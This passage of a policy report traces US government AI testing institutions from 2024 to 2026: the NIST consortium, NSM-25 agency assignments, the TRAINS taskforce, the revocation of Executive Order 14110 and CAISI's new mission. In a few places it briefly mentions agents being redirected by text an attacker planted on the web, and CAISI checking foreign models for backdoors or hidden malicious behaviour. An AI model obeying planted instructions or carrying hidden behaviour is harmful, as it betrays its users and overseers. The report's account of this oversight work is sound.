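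The members first gathered in person at the general meeting, held at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives the date as 7 December. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, a post by a member company, gives 3 December and describes a members-only event with remote attendance available. 3 December seems more likely, since 7 December was a Saturday.

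Members presented three pieces of work there. One was a voluntary template for organisations to share information about how they manage generative AI risks. It accompanied the Generative AI Profile, a guide NIST had already published, so in this case the consortium was helping people apply NIST's guidance.

Another presentation covered tests of whether models help people misuse chemistry or biology. It discussed capability assessment (what a model can do), threat modelling (who might misuse it, and how) and evaluation methodology (how to design the tests). This was a gap in AISI's own 2024 evaluations, which had tested only general laboratory skills. Testers can't learn much about danger from such scores unless they know which skills an attacker lacks and which steps a model would make easier. Threat modelling is meant to identify those skills and steps.

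The remaining presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, including safeguards on models that a developer runs as an online service. It was probably the closest of the three to red-teaming, but NIST did not name the group behind it. NIST's announcement lists the presentations' topics but not their findings, so a developer outside the consortium could learn very little from it.

### The workshop on agents' tools

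The consortium's clearest published result came from a workshop in January 2025, where about 140 experts discussed the tools that AI agents use. NIST reported the results that August in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which credits the consortium with helping to shape two ways of classifying these tools.

The participants were trying to give developers, testers and users a common vocabulary. A developer could then tell the companies building on its model which tools the agent can use and what their limits are. An outside researcher could report a flaw by the category of tool involved. NIST said nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive classification.

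Participants suggested seven ways to sort the tools: by what a tool does, what it can access, how much harm it could cause, how reliable it is, what form it takes, how easily people can monitor it, or how much freedom the agent has in using it. NIST developed two of these further. One, the functional classification, separates tools for perceiving (such as internet search), reasoning (such as a calculator) and acting (such as running code or making a phone call).

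The other classification combines what a tool is allowed to change with how far the developer can trust its surroundings. NIST's examples, in plainer words, are these:

| | Can only read | Can make limited changes | Can make changes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted surroundings | Looking things up in a set collection of documents | Working through one application's interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
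| Untrusted surroundings | Researching a question on the open web | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

The table helps readers interpret a test result. An agent that behaves well when it can only read documents may behave differently when it can operate a computer, and an agent that reads the open web may encounter text an attacker planted to redirect it. A developer that reports only that the agent passed therefore leaves out much of what a tester needs to know.

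The two classifications provide a vocabulary for describing agents, not a test. NIST did not recommend either as a standard, and it set no safety level for an agent in any of the six boxes. It invited readers to adapt both to their own needs.

### How much of NIST's guidance came from the consortium?

The document most likely to reflect the consortium's work is AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), because it covers the same topics as the consortium's groups on evaluations and red-teaming. The institute's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January and included a section on the whole AI supply chain.

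But NIST credits a different body, its Generative AI Public Working Group, with supporting the work on evaluation and red-teaming guidelines. Some people probably took part in both bodies. The institute also invited public comments on both drafts, so a consortium member could have influenced the text as any other commenter could. NIST's account doesn't show whether the consortium changed anything in the guidance.

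The consortium published one workshop paper and a few presentations, which is not much for a group of nearly 300 organisations. It may have achieved more, for instance by introducing AISI's staff to outside specialists who later helped them design tests. But such benefits leave little public evidence, and NIST has given outsiders few reasons to assume they occurred.

### A new name and new task groups

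In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that the consortium was supposed to help carry out. The consortium continued because each member had its own contract with NIST, which the revocation did not cancel. The consortium kept the word "safety" in its name for almost a year after Lutnick dropped it from the institute's name.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. NIST had expected to reopen applications in 2025. It now wanted the consortium to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and to promote the use of American AI technology. FedScoop traces the change to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended using the consortium to work with industry on a measurement science for AI. NIST also cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers AI research and standards but doesn't let NIST make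 a developer join or hand over a model.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that activities should "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had largely stopped. NIST didn't say when or why. Six task groups were to take over the work:

- A testing and validation group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes on to the standards process led by the private sector.
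- An annotation group helps to build a tool kit for assessing AI risks and impacts, for use in one of NIST's own evaluation programmes.
- An evaluation methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- A group on bias and other limitations works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on problems such as false information, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.
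- A documentation group designs templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- A chemical and biological security group, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for evaluating AI in those fields.

The evaluation methods group and the chemical and biological group seem closest to the earlier work on dangerous capabilities. None of the six groups has red-teaming in its name. The group working with IARPA studies attacks on models, but its aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, not to stop the public from misusing them.

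NIST later planned a group on agents, Task Group 8, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes as a forum on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation, with feedback from members of this group, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. ExecutiveGov calls the parent body the NIST SI Consortium, in line with Trump's order to write "super intelligence" for AI.

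### Did developers have too much influence?

Developers in the consortium helped decide how their own products should be tested. A company in that position could argue for tests that its models already pass, or against tests that are expensive to run. Large companies can also send staff to more meetings than small nonprofits can, so a large and varied membership doesn't guarantee a balanced discussion.

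NIST's guidance was voluntary, but in 2024 Biden's reporting duty was meant to draw on it, so a developer that narrowed the guidance could have narrowed its own legal duty.

IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine models properly. Independence seems just as important for the people who design the tests.

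NIST had a good reason to involve developers anyway. When it called for members in 2023, it argued that AI was changing quickly and that the consortium could help the approach to safety keep up. Government testers also depend on technical details that developers know best, as AISI's difficulties with the early version of o1 showed. A test can easily understate what a model can do if developers don't advise the testers. At the launch, AIwire quoted an assurance that NIST knew from long experience how to make sure "all voices are heard".

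These arguments justify asking developers for information and advice, but not keeping the discussions private. Outsiders could judge the developers' influence much better if they knew who had proposed what. NIST had promised in 2024 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

The amended 2026 agreement made it harder for members to speak publicly about the consortium. They may describe it only with a short statement NIST wrote, which includes the disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements, but must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. A member that thought developers had too much influence over a task group would apparently need NIST's permission to say so publicly.

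NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved wording, but does not specify what action. It does not threaten similar action against developers that do not share their models and test results.

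## What did the 2024 national security memorandum add?

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that gave testing work to the agencies that hold classified information relevant to dangerous capabilities. Some of these capabilities are hard to test without such information, which NIST could not share with most members of its consortium. To judge a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know which parts of the advice are right.

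The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) fulfilled a requirement of Executive Order 14110. Most of it concerns matters other than frontier model testing, such as visas for AI specialists, foreign spying on AI companies and the government's own use of AI. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counts more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies. The tasks on testing frontier models are in section 3.3.

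### Who was to test what

Biden divided the work by type of risk and by whether the tests were classified.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | A pilot project at the Department of Energy |
| Models acting autonomously | AISI | No agency named |

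AISI became the government's "primary" point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. Where appropriate, its tests were also to cover risks to privacy, free expression and other civil rights. Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. This arrangement would have spared companies separate, and perhaps conflicting, warnings from several agencies.

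The memorandum required the NSA to develop rapid, systematic tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. AISI's hacking tests used competition puzzles. The NSA could presumably compare a model's abilities with the methods of real attackers, which it knows from its intelligence work.

Biden's instructions to the Department of Energy were the most detailed. The work fell mainly to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal. The NNSA was to build automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models quickly and securely into its facilities. Once it had a frontier model at a suitable classification level, it had 30 days to finish an initial evaluation. It was to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes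 that might make it more capable. Testing modified versions matters because someone who gets hold of a model's weights can also fine-tune it.

Plans for classified biological and chemical tests were less advanced. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI first had to write a roadmap covering which tests to run, on what scale and in what order. They also had to work out how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for the development of offensive weapons. Homeland Security would supply information on threats and help interpret the results, and the Department of Energy would set up the pilot project.

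### What the president was to learn

At least once a year, AISI had to send the president a report, through the national security adviser, summarising the safety assessments it had run or received from others. It had to say whether any problems needed fixing, how well the fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. In the evaluations it published with its British counterpart, AISI avoided judging whether a model was safe to release, so the president would have received a franker account than the public did.

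The Department of Energy had to send the president a similar annual report on its nuclear and radiological evaluations and recommend whether corrective action was necessary. The NSA had to describe its activities under the memorandum in an appendix to reports by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, but it had no separate duty to report test results to the president.

### Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers

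NSM-25 did not require developers to provide models for any of these tests. Biden described the testing as voluntary and made AISI's first tests "subject to private sector cooperation". Shaw also concludes that the provisions on safe and trustworthy AI impose no obligations on private companies. AISI only had to "pursue" tests of unreleased models, so it could have complied even if every developer had refused. The Department of Energy's 30-day limit also began only when the NNSA had a model to test.

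The memorandum required agencies to carry out their tasks, but it created no right that a company or citizen could enforce in court. If the NSA missed a deadline, it was up to the president and his staff to respond. The tasks also depended on available funding, which constrained AISI because its budget was small.

Developers could still refuse testing, but those that wanted to sell to a national security agency had a stronger reason to cooperate, because refusing could lose them the sale. NSM-25 left agencies free to test products before buying them, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set rules for how they used AI. Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, an agency had to test it in a realistic context. Where practicable, officials who had not helped develop the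 system also had to evaluate it. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless testing showed that it worked and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks, though waivers were available.

### The TRAINS taskforce

NSM-25 told agencies to coordinate their tests but did not set up a joint body for testing frontier models. AISI created one less than four weeks later, on 20 November 2024: the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, AISI chaired it, and the other initial members were:

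- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

PNNL (2024), a laboratory in Washington State, announced in December that it was one of the ten.

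The taskforce's members were to develop new tests together, assess national security risks and run joint red-team exercises. Their subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as the risks that section 3.3 divides among agencies. AISI had the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while other agencies had much of the expertise on weapons. Through the taskforce, an Energy Department chemist could help AISI write a better test without the department first negotiating its own agreement with a developer.

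The TRAINS taskforce continued after the change of administration. According to a NIST update, it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, when CAISI was running it. Neither that update nor the original announcement names a model that the taskforce had tested.

### Which deadlines did the agencies meet?

Biden set the deadlines in days from the signing. They all fell after he left office on 20 January 2025.

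| Deadline | Agency | Task | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop the ability to run classified cyber tests | Unclear |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy | Seek to develop the ability to run nuclear and radiological tests | Unclear |
| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | Yes, if a test finished before the signing counts |
| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Issue guidance for developers | Only in draft |
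| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Develop or recommend ways to measure general capabilities | Unclear |
| 22 April 2025 | Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations | Unclear |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write the roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests | Unclear |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy | Set up the pilot project for those tests | Unclear |
| 21 July 2025 | AISI and Energy | Send the first reports to the president | Unclear |

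Much of this work would have been classified or confidential, so an agency could have finished on time without outsiders knowing.

The evidence is best for AISI's tests. With its British counterpart, AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in December 2024. It had also tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic released that model two days before Biden signed the memorandum. If both tests count, AISI met its target of two models more than four months before the deadline of 22 April 2025. If only tests after the signing count, it still needed one more by that date.

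CAISI probably tested another model eventually. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But NIST doesn't date the evaluations, and the total includes models already on the market.

Biden had also specified what to test for, but the published o1 evaluation covered only part of his list. The two institutes reported no results on chemical weapons or on whether the model would carry out malicious acts autonomously.

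AISI's guidance had to build on its July 2024 draft on misuse (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). It had to cover, among other things, how to measure capabilities relevant to weapons and hacking, test whether safeguards work, and deal with people using models to harass or impersonate others. AISI published a second draft in January 2025, three months before the deadline, which it met only if a draft counts as issued guidance.

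### Trump left it standing, then replaced it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office but did not revoke NSM-25, although the memorandum took its definitions from that order. In April 2025, the host of the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* said that the memorandum was "still in place". Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said that the administration's review of Biden's AI policies presumably covered it and that the memorandum's fate was still unknown.

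On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in section 3(f). That wording implies that NSM-25 had remained in force for just over 19 months after Biden signed it, so every deadline in the table passed while the instruction was formally in effect. AISI, by then renamed CAISI, and the Department of Energy each owed the president one annual report in that time. Trump replaced the memorandum about six weeks before the second reports were due.

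The memorandum's formal status is weak evidence of what the agencies did. Shaw pointed out in January 2025 that Trump could informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of it before issuing any new document. It is not clear whether he did.

The "associated guidance" presumably includes the companion framework. The Defense Department's web page *Pathway to AI Readiness* still listed the framework as a resource on 24 June 2026, probably because the department had not updated the page.

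### Testing under the new memorandum

Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, and its public text does not mention CAISI. The memorandum drops the 30-day rule for sharing results with the institute and the annual testing reports to the president. CAISI remained the main contact for developers because Lutnick had separately given it that role. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain further testing tasks.

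The NSA and the Department of Energy did not need NSM-25 to test models with a developer's consent, so they did not have to stop when it ended. NIST's May 2026 announcement says that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. It does not say which agencies had taken part or describe any separate tests by the NSA or the Department of Energy.

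NSPM-11 required both agencies, along with the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026 to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships could include joint red-team exercises. By the same date, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Trump also wanted plans for an AI test range.

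Developers could still refuse to join these partnerships. But Trump told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against the new memorandum's policies, a threat that NSM-25 had lacked. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Another calls for rigorous testing of the AI that agencies adopt, so a vendor that kept obstructing such tests might lose its contract. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing arrangements.

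Outside observers disagreed about whether the change made policy more or less cautious. The privacy group EPIC titled its account *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees NSPM-11 and Trump's executive order of 2 June as signs of a more cautious approach. On the testing of models meant for the public, EPIC's description fits NSPM-11 better, because the memorandum's public text sets no target for pre-release tests and requires no report on their findings. The June order supports Klare's reading more than NSPM-11 does, because it gave the NSA a part in deciding which models' hacking abilities call for testing before release.

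## How was the 2023 policy undone in 2025, and what survived?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told his advisers to look for anything else agencies had done under it. Much of what the Biden administration had built around the order still existed months later because it didn't legally depend on the order.

### Two orders in one week

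Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a single line, section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. His stated reasons for the revocations were diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and he did not mention AI. The order did not explicitly end the Commerce Department's collection of reports from developers, but it removed the instruction to collect them.

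Agencies had also taken many actions under Biden's orders, and these did not end automatically when Trump signed the revocation. He asked the directors of his Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review them and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". He gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, added a separate review for AI. Trump's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security were to examine all actions taken under Executive Order 14110, including regulations, and identify any that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that would take time, they were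 to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

This kind of clean-up has precedents. Richards notes that when Barack Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also told agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them.

Trump set no deadline for the AI review and did not require his advisers to publish their findings. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18. Biden's administration had told agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them, according to Fortune (2025). OMB issued its replacements on 3 April.

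Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, but some official documents credit Executive Order 14179 of 23 January instead. The White House did so in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), as did Trump in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Executive Order 14179 has no revoking clause and refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Trump correctly named Executive Order 14148 in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, printed with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

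Trump dropped Biden's instructions for making cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs, but kept the national emergency on which the plan relied. Obama had declared that emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Trump also wrote to the Speaker to tell Congress that it remained in effect.

### The stated reasons and the critics' answer

Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so it was expected (Route Fifty, *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order*, 2025). In the January fact sheet, the White House accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said his requirements would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. In Executive Order 14179, Trump added that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By December he was calling Biden's order an "attempt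 to paralyze this industry".

Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the change. He told the Washington Examiner that Biden had tried to "tightly monitor and control the design and governance of new models" (*Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, 2025).

"Monitor" fairly describes the reporting duty, but "control" is much less accurate because no model had to pass a standard. Other parts of the White House text of Biden's order support the administration's case better. Section 4.3 directed officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and section 4.4 called for recommendations on regulating models that could help with weapons. A company could reasonably have expected heavier rules to follow the reports.

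Critics thought the requirements Trump removed were very modest. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank, asked whether it had been "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about their safety tests. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she called the repeal politically motivated and said it had "no thoughtful replacement". The privacy group EPIC (2025) said there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back.

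EPIC was right that the administration offered no such evidence. The reporting duty had not stopped xAI from training Grok-3, for example. But the government had collected reports only once, so there was little basis for judging the burden of a permanent system. Nelson's complaint about a replacement was accurate in January 2025, and Trump did not sign his own order on testing frontier models until June 2026, more than 16 months later.

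A visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution expected less to change. The fellow told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the broad outlines of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI, and doubted that the new administration would want advanced models to reach hostile actors. On government testing, that expectation has proved more accurate than either side's rhetoric.

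### How long does each kind of measure last?

Executive orders do not expire when a president leaves office. According to Richards, an order stays in force until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority changes or revokes it. A new president can normally revoke one immediately, without consulting anyone.

Congress can prevent this by writing an order's terms into a statute. It did so with sanctions on Russia that had begun as executive orders, and a president who wants to lift them now has to follow the procedure in the statute. Congress never did the same for the reporting duty in Biden's order.

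A final rule normally stays in force after the order that prompted it is revoked, because repealing it usually takes another rulemaking. People harmed by the repeal may also be able to sue. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip the usual proposal and comment period for "good cause". *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that on 9 April 2025 Trump told agencies to use that exception to repeal certain rules as unlawful. A proposed rule has less protection, since an agency can abandon it by not finalizing it.

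Revoking an order doesn't cancel a contract that an agency has signed with a company, even if the order prompted it. The contract lasts as long as its terms provide. AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI were not legally binding, though, so in practice they depended on both sides wanting to continue.

AISI, the main part of the infrastructure for testing frontier models, survived Trump's rescission of Biden's order. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), a short piece for Lawfare, carried a summary line saying that Trump had reversed the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". In early 2025, The Conference Board, a business research group, wrote that AISI's future was unclear but that the institute had "a separate legal foundation" from Biden's order. That was true only in the sense that NIST, AISI's parent agency, has statutory powers. AISI itself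 depended on its department's support and funding, and Lutnick could probably have closed it without asking Congress.

The revocation removed only the instruction to keep surveying companies. A duty based on a statute can outlast the order that announced it if an agency has already imposed that duty, and Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) made the January 2024 survey compulsory. A company that had never answered the survey was probably still required to do so after the revocation, although BIS was unlikely to insist. Section 705 also continued to prohibit officials from disclosing the answers they already had.

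### Could anyone have challenged the revocation in court?

*Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, limits how presidents can dismantle policies as well as create them. Section 705 lets the president decide whether to demand reports, so Trump needed no new authority to stop demanding them. But he could not have repealed section 705 by executive order, or refused to carry out something Congress had required.

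Trump had run into this limit in his first term, when he ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which restrict their cooperation with immigration enforcement. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court applied Justice Jackson's framework and ruled that he could not withhold the money without authorisation from Congress. Richards recounts that the court refused to rely on a memorandum in which the Attorney General had interpreted the order more narrowly, partly because it didn't match the order's text and seemed to be a response to the lawsuit.

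A suit against the revocation of Biden's AI order would have had almost no chance. A president's actions can't be challenged directly under the APA, and *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, finds no coherent legal framework for reviewing presidential orders directly. Challengers would normally sue the agency instead, but BIS had repealed nothing and had only stopped asking for reports.

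Like Biden's order, both of Trump's January orders include a standard clause saying that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". A safety group therefore couldn't use Executive Order 14179 to force Trump's advisers to finish their review, and it couldn't have used Biden's order to make Commerce collect more reports. The clause doesn't affect rights from other sources, so if BIS had published a developer's confidential answers, the developer could still have argued that BIS had broken section 705.

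### How often do presidents revoke orders?

About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked. A change of party in the White House makes little difference. According to Good Authority, a political science site, annual reversals averaged 7.8% after a change of party and 7.1% after a transition within the same party. The likely reason is that most orders are routine and administrative, so a new president has no reason to reverse them.

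Orders that set policy on divisive subjects are more likely to be reversed than routine orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden's AI order resembled the 1992 order much more than it did a routine one.

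Trump's January 2025 revocation list was also unusually long, with 67 executive orders among its 78 items. In their first years in office, George W. Bush had revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump 11 of Obama's. Ronald Reagan revoked over 360 with one order in 1986, but most of those had long been obsolete. The Congressional Research Service suggests that one possible reason for the growing number of early orders is that presidents who make more policy by executive order leave their successors more to reverse.

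Political scientists disagree about how fragile policy made by executive order is. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, argues that earlier research had largely ignored how easily later administrations can change executive orders, and explains an order's lifespan partly by fixed characteristics of the order itself. *Persistent Unilateral Action* instead emphasizes the power of interest groups, arguing that a sympathetic president's order can help a weak group, and that this help gradually softens the opposition, so the policy may be hard to remove by the time an unsympathetic president takes office.

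Biden's reporting duty never got that kind of support. It applied to a handful of companies, which tolerated it but had no strong reason to defend it. The companies' answers were secret, so no researchers, journalists or customers had come to rely on them. The people who wanted to keep the duty were mostly in advocacy groups, and they lost nothing they had been using when it was revoked.

Biden signed another AI order on 14 January 2025, to speed up the building of data centres for AI, but Trump left it off the list of orders he revoked six days later. Frazier suggests he did so because he wanted the industry to grow. The order stood until 23 July 2025, when Trump revoked it in another order, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Leaving the order in place at first fits the interest-group explanation, since AI companies badly wanted data centres. But Trump may have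 agreed with the policy, so the case doesn't settle the argument.

### What survived

| Measure | Legal footing | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Executive Order 14110, using section 705 of the DPA | Trump ended it on 20 January 2025 | BIS had no final rule that could keep it going |
| Proposed reporting rule | A draft that BIS based on section 705 | BIS never finished it | A draft binds nobody, so BIS didn't have to repeal it |
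| AISI | A Commerce Department decision, within NIST's general powers | It survived, and Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 | Commerce kept it and continued to fund it |
| AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Non-binding memoranda | The revocation did not end them | They depended on their own terms, which are not public |
| Consortium | Research agreements between NIST and each member | It survived, though it seems to have been largely inactive until 2026 | The agreements did not depend on the order |
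| National security memorandum (NSM-25) | A separate presidential directive to agencies | It stood until Trump replaced it in June 2026 | Revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum |
| Procurement memoranda (M-24-10 and M-24-18) | OMB's instructions to agencies | OMB replaced them in April 2025 | Trump ordered OMB to revise them |

The reporting duty was the only measure in the table that had ever compelled developers to do anything, and it was the first to end. Everything that survived the spring of 2025 was voluntary for developers. This was partly for legal reasons, because Biden's administration had imposed the reporting duty through the order itself and used other instruments for the rest. It also reflected Trump's complaint about government control, which did not conflict with having a testing body that companies could ignore.

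Legal footing alone is a poor guide to which policies survived. Trump could have revoked NSM-25 with a signature, as he did the AI order, yet it lasted over 16 months longer. It was still in place after he signed a second list of revocations in March 2025, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump could quietly tell agencies to drop the tasks the memorandum set, and unlike the AI order, it had not been a campaign issue.

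The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to give agencies guidance on using AI, so Trump could change the guidance in OMB's memoranda much more easily than he could end it.

### Would a final rule have saved the reporting duty?

BIS had 101 days between the end of its comment period and Trump's inauguration. A final rule issued in that time would have survived the revocation. It could have relied on section 705 and the 2012 order on industry surveys, which Trump did not revoke. Developers would then have had to file on 15 April 2025, unless BIS had changed the rule first.

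But the review under Executive Order 14179 covered regulations, so the rule would have been an obvious target. The DPA exempts rules issued under it from much of the APA but still requires at least 30 days for public comment. BIS could therefore have proposed a repeal in the spring, using the same procedure as for the rule itself, and perhaps finished by the end of the year. It could have explained the repeal by saying that the policy the rule served no longer existed. A court would still have expected BIS to address its own earlier argument that it needed this information for national defence.

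Congress could have acted faster. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it cancel a new rule by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber because senators can't filibuster it. The president then has to sign the resolution, or Congress has to override his veto. A new Congress can also use this procedure on rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the previous one, a period that in this case began in August 2024. BIS didn't propose its rule until September, so Congress could have used the procedure on any final version. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House.

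Once a rule is cancelled under this act, the agency can't issue a new one in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A final rule in late 2024 could therefore have left supporters of reporting worse off than the abandoned draft did, because a future president can still tell BIS to propose the draft rule again, as long as the DPA is still in force.

BIS could also have made the rule largely ineffective without repealing it. Under the draft, companies had to give details about security and red-team results only when BIS asked, so if BIS had asked nothing, it would have received almost no information about safety. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Probably no one would have sued anyway, because the companies would have welcomed the reprieve and an advocacy group would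 have struggled to show a legal injury.

A final rule would therefore probably have delayed the end of the reporting duty by a few months to a year. That delay could have been somewhat useful, because BIS might have received notifications about the first models above the threshold. But the officials deciding which questions to ask would have been the ones who wanted to end the duty.

The duty needed its own statute, as the Center for AI Policy had urged, to survive a hostile president for longer than that. Even with a statute, Trump could have appointed officials who enforced the duty as lightly as the law allowed.

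## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan assign to CAISI, and was it done?

After Trump ended the reporting duty, the government relied on developers' voluntary cooperation with AISI to learn about unreleased models. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, and in July the White House assigned it several tasks in the AI Action Plan. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five American developers. But the White House removed its director in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. As of November it had no permanent leader.

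### A new name and a changed mission

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" adopted "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He didn't say which standards, and AISI never had the power to impose any. He then promised that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

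The statement is clearer about specific tasks. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick did not mention models acting autonomously, although Biden had directed the institute to test for that too, in a national security memorandum that was still in force.

He also told CAISI to assess what foreign AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and whether they contain backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour. CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is an odd assignment because CAISI is a laboratory and its closest partner is a British government body.

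The voluntary testing of American models continued the institute's core mission under a new name, which is how ARI described the change as a whole. The work on foreign models was a bigger change, and it produced most of what CAISI later published.

### What the plan recommended

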